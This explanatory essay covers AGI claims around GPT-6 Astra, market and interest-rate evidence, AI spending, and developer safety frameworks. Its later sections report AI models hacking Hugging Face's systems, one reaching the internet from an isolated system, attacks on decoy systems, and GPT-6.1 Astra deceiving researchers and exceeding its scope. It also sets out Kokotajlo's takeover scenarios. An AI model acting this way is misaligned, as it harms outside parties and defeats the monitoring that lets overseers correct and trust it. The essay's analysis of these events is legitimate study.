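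Altman had already explained in February, in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), why OpenAI no longer wanted such clauses. He said that OpenAI considered AGI "a near term thing now" and was not signing new deals that would stop when it arrived. He also said that people defined AGI in different ways. Together, these remarks explain why AGI made a bad trigger. A vague condition does little harm while everyone expects it to remain unmet for decades, but once it might be met during the contract, neither side can tell what the contract is worth. A fixed date avoids this problem, even if AGI matters as much as OpenAI expects.

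### Amazon's undisclosed milestones

Some reports suggested that Amazon had agreed to a new AGI condition when it invested in OpenAI in February 2026. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American financial regulator, does not confirm this. Amazon committed $15 billion at once and another $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. GeekWire found that the companies had redacted the milestone in the published agreement. Altman had told CNBC that he ruled out deals that stop at AGI, which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone was not AGI. But his remark leaves that possibility open, because meeting this condition would have started a payment, not stopped a deal.

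Amazon did not wait for the condition to be met. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July, although OpenAI had not listed its shares, and that Amazon gave no reason. UDN's *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Amazon agreed to pay despite the unmet conditions after OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. Amazon seems to have cared more about gaining OpenAI's business than about the milestone, whatever it was.

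### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just over four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. He predicted that people would later date its creation to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

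Huang had a strong financial interest in saying so. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had agreed in February to put $30 billion into OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In one, in March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, a test he did not mention in September.

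The best evidence for the claim was Astra's performance on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The score depends on the harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that, unlike the standard one, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is closer to what Astra can do when a developer builds software to suit it.

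Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This is some evidence of AGI under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. But the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody has tested Astra on several of the abilities in question. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, but a more capable internal model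 had produced it.

The results are weakest for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business tasks that involve several steps and programs. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. A business that relied on Astra for such work would still need people to catch its failures.

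### How share prices moved

American markets were closed on Monday 7 September, so investors could first respond to Huang on Tuesday. Roytburg reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, and those in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia's shares fell 2%. She concludes that investors either did not believe Huang or had already "priced in" AGI, meaning they had bought the shares earlier because they expected AGI to come.

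A few days of share prices are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a share would be worth $200 if AGI had arrived and $100 if it had not. Investors who think there is a 5% chance that AGI has arrived will pay about $105, and investors who think the chance is 95% will pay about $195. If Huang's post changes nobody's mind, the price stays the same in both cases. Inferring investors' beliefs from the price level would require knowing the $100 and $200 values, which nobody does. Investors might also agree that AGI had arrived but expect it to make little difference to a company's profits, in which case the share would be worth about the same either way.

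Other news made the moves harder to interpret. Astra had been public since the previous Thursday, so investors could already judge the model before Huang commented on it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies that depended most on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year behind. He thinks traders sell Nvidia shares to pay for others, such as CoreWeave's. If he is right, investors were responding to competition between AI companies and might have made the same trades without any mention of AGI.

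Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to expectations of AGI for more basic reasons. The two leading AI developers were still private. Competition could keep AI companies' profits low, as it did for the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, even if their products transformed the economy. Investors who feared a catastrophe might sell shares and buy gold. AGI could also lower Nvidia's share price by raising interest rates, because distant profits are worth less today when rates are high.

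### The interest-rate test

Halperin would look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, these rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. The three economists also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

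The argument is usually put as an equation. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, set out a model that, if future growth is known, reduces to approximately

*r* = ρ + δ + γ × *g*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer to have things now. The term δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless. Extinction would do this, but so would abundance so great that nobody needed savings, and the bond market cannot tell the two apart. The last term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich.

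Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates, which corresponds to a γ of 1. If impatience adds one point to the real rate and there is no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 11% when growth is 10%. Halperin thinks an effect this large would "swamp everything else" that influences rates.

Real rates are far from that level. Roytburg reports that they have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. The yield on inflation-protected ten-year Treasury bonds was about −1% then, so a rise of that size would put it at roughly 2% to 3%. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 to fight inflation, which explains much of the change without AI. In 2023, Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors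 were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are weaker evidence than this suggests if investors are unsure. Suppose they compare two futures over the next 30 years. In one, growth stays at 2%. In the other, it stays at 2% for ten years and then rises to 10%. If γ is 1 and nothing else changes, the equation's full version gives these results:

| Chance that investors give to fast growth | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
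|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 5.3 |

A 50% chance of fast growth raises interest rates less than a third as much as certainty would. Savers will need a bond's payout most if growth stays slow, so they keep buying bonds until they are nearly sure of becoming rich. Current rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of 10% growth within a decade or so, but investors could still see a substantial chance of it.

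Other economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the goods people already have or new ones, and the two may affect saving differently. Someone who expects to own five cars has little reason to save, but someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds 30 healthy years may save a lot to afford it.

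Caleb Maresca of New York University makes a more formal objection, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the real return on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Unlike the simple equation, Maresca's model allows for differences between people, so average income can rise quickly while many workers lose their wages. People who fear this have a strong reason to hold safe bonds, and if enough of them buy, rates will fall. If Maresca is right, low rates are compatible with confident expectations of AGI, so the test fails.

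### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can ask whether interest rates move when AI improves, rather than whether they are high. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They measured the change in yields, the interest that buyers earn, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points. Yields on corporate bonds and inflation-protected bonds fell similarly.

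Chow and colleagues' argument implies the opposite if the releases brought AGI closer. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, to expect slower growth, or some of both. They found that greater uncertainty about growth did not explain the fall. Investors might have expected even better models and been disappointed each time, but forecast dates for AGI were getting earlier over the same period.

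The results are also suspiciously large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the releases together would have lowered yields by 1.5 percentage points over two years in which yields averaged about 4.25%. The periods around the releases cover well over half of those two years, so they also include a lot of news about inflation and central banks. Andrews and Farboodi have to assume that the timing of releases was unrelated to that news.

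Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, about half of them "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Taken together, the releases had an effect close to zero.

If investors were reacting to AI's progress towards AGI, the best models should have moved yields most. Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to how good a model was, how close it came to the best available, or whether forecasters on Metaculus had brought their date for AGI forward around the time of its release. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, since open models spread the gains more widely and may lead more firms to borrow for their own systems. The pattern may also be a coincidence, as Björkegren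 warns that there is little data.

### What capital spending follows

Companies are spending heavily on AI regardless of what bond investors think. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion at the start of the year. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that the company raised this to about $220 billion in July.

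Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributes the spending to demand. He told CNBC that the company pays for land, power and chips 18 to 24 months before they earn any revenue, so the money it spends in 2026 buys capacity for 2028. The faster its cloud business grows, the more it builds. Altman gave the same account of OpenAI's plans. The 2026 figures fit this explanation, since Amazon raised its budget when its cloud revenue was growing at the fastest rate in more than four years. Amazon still expected to have too little capacity for its customers, according to Gerut (2026), *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Amazon's shares rose more than 9% after it published those results, while Nvidia's fell after both AGI declarations for which Roytburg gives a share price.

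Some of that revenue comes from companies that the cloud providers finance. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. According to Fortune (2025), investors have called such deals circular because OpenAI makes no profit and will need future income to pay what it owes. Altman replied that OpenAI was taking a "forward bet" that its revenue would continue to grow. He later accepted that the arrangement would be merely circular unless customers outside the industry paid for AI.

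By a rough calculation, the equipment bought for $725 billion has to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs if it lasts five years and the companies want a 10% annual return. The combined annual revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026 was about $135 billion, so present sales would not be enough. But $190 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $30 trillion that the world's knowledge workers earn. The spending could pay off if AI made those workers slightly more productive, so a company does not have to believe in AGI to invest. Some of the money also goes to buildings that last for decades or to other business, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

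Rivalry probably adds to the spending. A cloud company that builds too little risks losing customers to one that has spare capacity, so it may prefer to build too much. Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both developers too. They may want whichever company wins to rent their computers, or they may think the first to reach AGI will gain so much that they must own part of every contender. In 2026, revenue, rivalry and belief in AGI all encouraged companies to spend more, so we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed. If companies kept building through a year in which revenue fell, customer demand would no longer be enough to explain the spending.

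Investment also affects when capability milestones arrive, because more computing power brings them closer. If software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, and computing power grows at the same rate, effective compute grows about sixfold a year. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then be a little under four years away. If companies stopped adding computing power, software progress alone would take about seven and a half years to reach it, or longer if researchers ran short of chips for experiments. A one-time doubling of the available computing power, with growth continuing as before, would bring the milestone forward by only four or five months.

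Sustained growth in spending therefore matters far more than one large investment, and the 2026 growth rate cannot last long. Another three years of 77% growth would raise the four companies' annual spending to about $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the current American economy. Long before spending reached that level, the companies would need far more revenue from AI to pay for it. Without that revenue, they would have to build more slowly, which would delay milestones that depend on computing power.

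## Whether serious risk begins at AGI

If spending brings capable AI sooner, it also brings the dangers sooner, but people disagree about when those dangers become serious. Some expect risk to rise sharply once AI is about as capable as people in general. Others think each danger has its own threshold, so AI might help someone make a biological weapon long before it could run a company. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, think risk depends mainly on the access and autonomy that people give AI.

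### One threshold, several or none

The best argument for a general threshold is that people supervise AI partly by checking its work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities move further ahead of its supervisor's. An accountant can spot a trainee's false entry but may miss one made by a system that knows tax law better than she does. If AI overtook people at most tasks at about the same time, people would lose this check in most fields at once. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo similarly suggests that the skills needed to gain power might be so closely related that AI would go quickly from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything.

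AI's jaggedness counts against this argument, because AI overtakes its supervisors in some fields years before it does in others. Jaggedness also supports the view that each danger has its own threshold. Breaking into computers and making a pathogen require different knowledge, and only the second requires laboratory work. A model with a poor memory and no common sense could still be good enough at one of these tasks to do great harm.

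The dangers are partly connected, though, because crossing one threshold could make the others more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act on its own for long periods might get past the monitoring and isolation OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

If access matters most, the same model can be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with an internet connection. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They want developers to train AI to behave well, but also to limit its access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy. Those restrictions offer less protection as AI gets better at finding security flaws.

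### The point of no return

All three answers are about when AI could do serious harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should care about an earlier date, the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He called this the point of no return.

For example, suppose researchers need six years to learn how to make a certain kind of AI safe, and companies will build it in 2034. If nobody can delay the companies, the research has to start by 2028. Someone who waited for AGI to arrive would start six years late, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong by then.

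Kokotajlo gives three examples of how people could pass this point before AI controls anything. In one, a company has built a superhuman system and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and competitors will soon release their own. In another, ordinary AI products earn so much money that politicians won't slow development down, even though safety research is falling behind. In the third, AI is good at persuasion but not much else, and it has damaged public debate so badly that governments no longer take warnings seriously. The last two could happen before AGI.

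He also expects the point of no return to come before AI visibly speeds up economic growth, although he says his arguments are not conclusive. To transform the economy, AI has to become cheap, and companies have to design products and build factories, but a single expensive system might be enough to gain political influence. An AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought could not replace many office workers, but a government could easily afford its advice. At first, AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade the authorities that existing safety measures were good enough, and would not need to seize power. Some respected people would already be saying that the measures were sufficient.

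Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not speed up noticeably until about 1850. Someone who used growth to judge whether the balance of power was changing would have noticed the change about 150 years too late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison. It shows that conquest can come before faster growth, but not how often it does.

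More seriously, nobody could observe the point of no return when it came. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually, perhaps over several years, and says the process may already have begun. A company or government therefore cannot use the point of no return as a trigger for action. Its date also depends on what people could still do late in the process. Someone who thinks governments could shut down a dangerous system after its release will place the date much later than Kokotajlo does. Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people's work, marks a late limit for the date.

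Events since 2020 have made some of his scenarios more likely and others less likely. He described the opposition to dangerous AI as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for slower development, which would make it harder to convince governments that only eccentrics were worried. But the enormous spending on data centres makes it more plausible that financial pressure will prevent a slowdown.

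### How safety thresholds work

Safety thresholds are meant to make developers act before a danger becomes real. A company first writes a threat model, which describes how AI could cause a disaster. It then decides which abilities the AI would need, tests for those abilities, and adds safeguards if the AI has them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly cause such harm, the relevant ability is measurable, and the harm would be new, severe, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three kinds of capability meet this standard, and each has two levels.

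| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
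| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman AI scientist or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

A model at the High level needs protection against theft during development. For biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

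To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It starts with automated tests. If a score passes a level OpenAI chose in advance, experts may investigate further, for example by trying to misuse the model themselves. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decision.

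The framework mentions AGI as OpenAI's mission, but none of its thresholds depends on AGI. The closest threshold is the Critical level for self-improvement, which is similar to the milestone that AI Futures Project and others consider decisive. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which would be well short of fivefold progress, although METR studied a different company and measured from a different starting point.

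Google DeepMind has a similar system for misuse, called the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But DeepMind's safeguards against misuse depend on tests for particular dangerous abilities, which a much less general system might have. A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks such an ability. If the model has the ability, the developer has to show that people who tried hard to get around the safeguards failed.

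In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not improve in large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it. If so, developers can use forecasts to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Shah and colleagues also think automated research might greatly speed up progress, which would leave less time to prepare. Suppose a developer starts work on safeguards when its best model needs ten times more effective compute to cross a threshold. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the developer has about 15 months. If progress is five times faster, it has about three months.

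Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, worked in much the same way. Versions before 2026 named abilities such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, or doing the whole job of a junior AI researcher. Once a model had one of these abilities, Anthropic had to protect the model better. OpenAI acknowledges that its practice of writing separate capabilities and safeguards reports parallels Anthropic's.

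Anthropic had also promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company is least likely to have such a lead when the race is close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's framework has a weaker version of this exception. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more cautious than the other developer.

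Even without this exception, the promise is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the framework better organised than its predecessor but "not much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This omission matters because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

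The framework also leaves out slow harms. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under it in 2025 because the risk did not fit its criteria, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. But one of Kokotajlo's three routes to the point of no return is AI that is good at persuasion and little else. The damage in that scenario builds up over years, with no single event that kills thousands of people, so a company could stay within every threshold and still contribute to it.

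### What slowed OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High under its cybersecurity thresholds. It added safeguards, as its framework required, but kept releasing more capable models. By September it had designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Over the summer and autumn it paused several kinds of work, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
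|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Its models had broken into another company's systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra might be Critical |
| August | Paused some training of models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | The July incident, with Astra's abilities as an added concern |
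| September | Released Astra with limits on its advanced cybersecurity abilities | Astra was Critical |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in tests |

The July incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below the point at which it had promised to halt development.

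The conditions of the test seem to have mattered as much as the models' abilities. The models were less likely than usual to refuse dangerous requests, because OpenAI was measuring their full abilities and expected isolation to contain them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests suggested the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the incident. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but if it is right, the same model was safer with customers than in OpenAI's test. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold can be dangerous, because developers have to remove some safeguards to do it.

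OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for its two-week pause in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cites both the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that Astra was Critical as reasons. The company told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident in order to make its research systems more secure. The incident was probably the main reason, since the pause covered other models too.

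The threshold more clearly affected how OpenAI worked on Astra. On 7 August, when the company concluded it could not rule out Critical abilities, it began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to the model and paused projects that did not comply. A significant number of these were still on hold 11 days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because Astra had no part in the July incident, these measures are the best evidence that a threshold changed what a developer did.

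However, OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It could argue that it had specified controls good enough for the Critical level and that the remaining work met them, but outsiders had no standard to compare those controls with, because the 2025 framework left it to be written later. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

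OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after restarting its largest training run, and launched the model two days later. OpenAI had already acted because Astra might cross the threshold, and it made the formal decision when it considered most of the problem solved.

The designation affected who could use Astra's full abilities. Experts had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relied on monitoring and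 access restrictions.

More capable models did not always behave worse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up decoy systems to test whether models would attack them instead of doing their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra, which was better at hacking, never did. This is encouraging, although a model might also behave well because it recognises a decoy. Gangwar (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be better still, especially at working without human help, but that it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

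OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On either account, OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, not because of a capability threshold. A framework based only on capabilities would not have distinguished GPT-6 Astra from a less obedient model with the same abilities. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this difference, since it counts a model's good behaviour as one possible safeguard.

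### How long the pauses lasted

The September pause began after a model in training reached an outside chatbot from a system that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed those flaws and now trains its most advanced models without internet access, which it says will continue until it has adequate safeguards.

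The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and stopped only some of OpenAI's work. The largest training run was on hold for longer, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. That delay is very short compared with the many years Lifland thinks it will take to make superintelligent AI safe.

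The new monitoring may slow research for longer. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company can therefore run those models about 17% less, but a company that is rapidly adding chips can make up for this within months.

Competitors did not all slow down at the same time. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later delayed its next model. A pause by one company slows AI progress as a whole much less than a pause by all of them, because customers and researchers can use another company's models in the meantime.

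OpenAI has since begun to rely less on thresholds. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document, before every advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused, why it is safe to continue. Ideally they would write a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

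OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. Each review considers what the model can do and what it will have access to. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, its good behaviour matters more. This approach is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risk depends on access, but OpenAI still uses capability to decide how strong the protections must be. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

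### What laws use as triggers

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers for regulation that are easier to check than dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Illinois uses the developer's revenue, and neither trigger requires anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records without testing the model. The developer can't lower the figure by training the model to do badly on tests. But compute is only a sign of capability, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, then in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about a sixteenth of the compute.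 A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold.

Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, so a law that uses it can spare universities and small start-ups. It also gives some idea of how many people use a company's products. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a company could build a hazardous model with investors' money before selling anything.

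OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its compliance with the law and depends on compute thresholds, while its own separate Preparedness Framework depends on what models can do. The law applies even when a company would prefer to ignore a risk, but a compute threshold may miss a small, dangerous model. The company's tests could identify that model, but the company also decides what to do about the results.

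### Whether declaring AGI matters for safety

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a company's announcement of AGI would give safety researchers no reason to change their plans. The events of September 2026 mostly support this claim. OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical and restricted its use before Greg Brockman suggested it might be AGI. The restrictions depended on tests of the model's hacking ability, and neither Brockman's remark nor Jensen Huang's changed what it could do.

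Sarma and colleagues also want governments to base safety measures on specific changes in capability. For example, they would look at whether AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity or makes existing protections against biological weapons less effective. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. An observer can check for these changes without deciding what counts as AGI.

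But the claim is too strong if there is good evidence for the announcement. A list of thresholds covers only the dangers someone has thought to include and knows how to test for. OpenAI's framework names several abilities that the company cannot yet measure well enough to set thresholds for, such as evading shutdown, undermining safeguards and hiding abilities during tests. AI that really matched people at most cognitive tasks would probably have several of these abilities at once, and it might also be good at things nobody had listed.

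Safety researchers also have reason to pay attention to announcements about AGI because OpenAI promised in its charter to help a competitor that came close to AGI first. If OpenAI kept that promise, a convincing announcement by another company could end part of the race between them.

Evidence of AGI would also weaken existing safety arguments. Developers usually justify releasing a model below a threshold by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. If independent tests found that a new model matched people across most kinds of work, safety researchers would have to recheck every ability they had assumed it lacked, and limit its access until they finished.

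## How AGI timelines are argued from milestones

Anyone who wants safeguards ready before AGI arrives needs some idea of when that will be. Most forecasters estimate this by choosing a milestone, projecting a trend to the point where AI reaches it, and adding the time AI then takes to change the world.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, takes all three steps in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. His milestone is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks the models are in a sense already clever enough, but get confused, make things up and act poorly on their own. He relies largely on METR's time horizons to judge how fast these faults are disappearing. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His delay, the "diffusion gap", runs from AGI until AI actually does half of all knowledge work. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting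 less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. Adding the two middle estimates gives a date of about 2044.

Setting out the steps lets a reader who rejects the 2044 date identify the step they disagree with. It also shows how many separate guesses the date depends on.

### Choosing the milestone

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. They gave the same chance of FAOL, which applies that standard to every occupation, by 2116. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the HLMI date had moved to 2042 and the FAOL date to 2098. Researchers' estimate of the time until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

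Each of these dates is the year in which the respondents' average forecast reaches 50%, not the typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gives probabilities for three years, for example a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. The 2023 average curve for HLMI reached 10% by 2027, so the respondents as a group were far less sure than a single date suggests.

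The estimated date also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a set of years and asked how likely HLMI was by each, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, while the second put it 17 years away, in 2040. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally to get the headline date of 2047.

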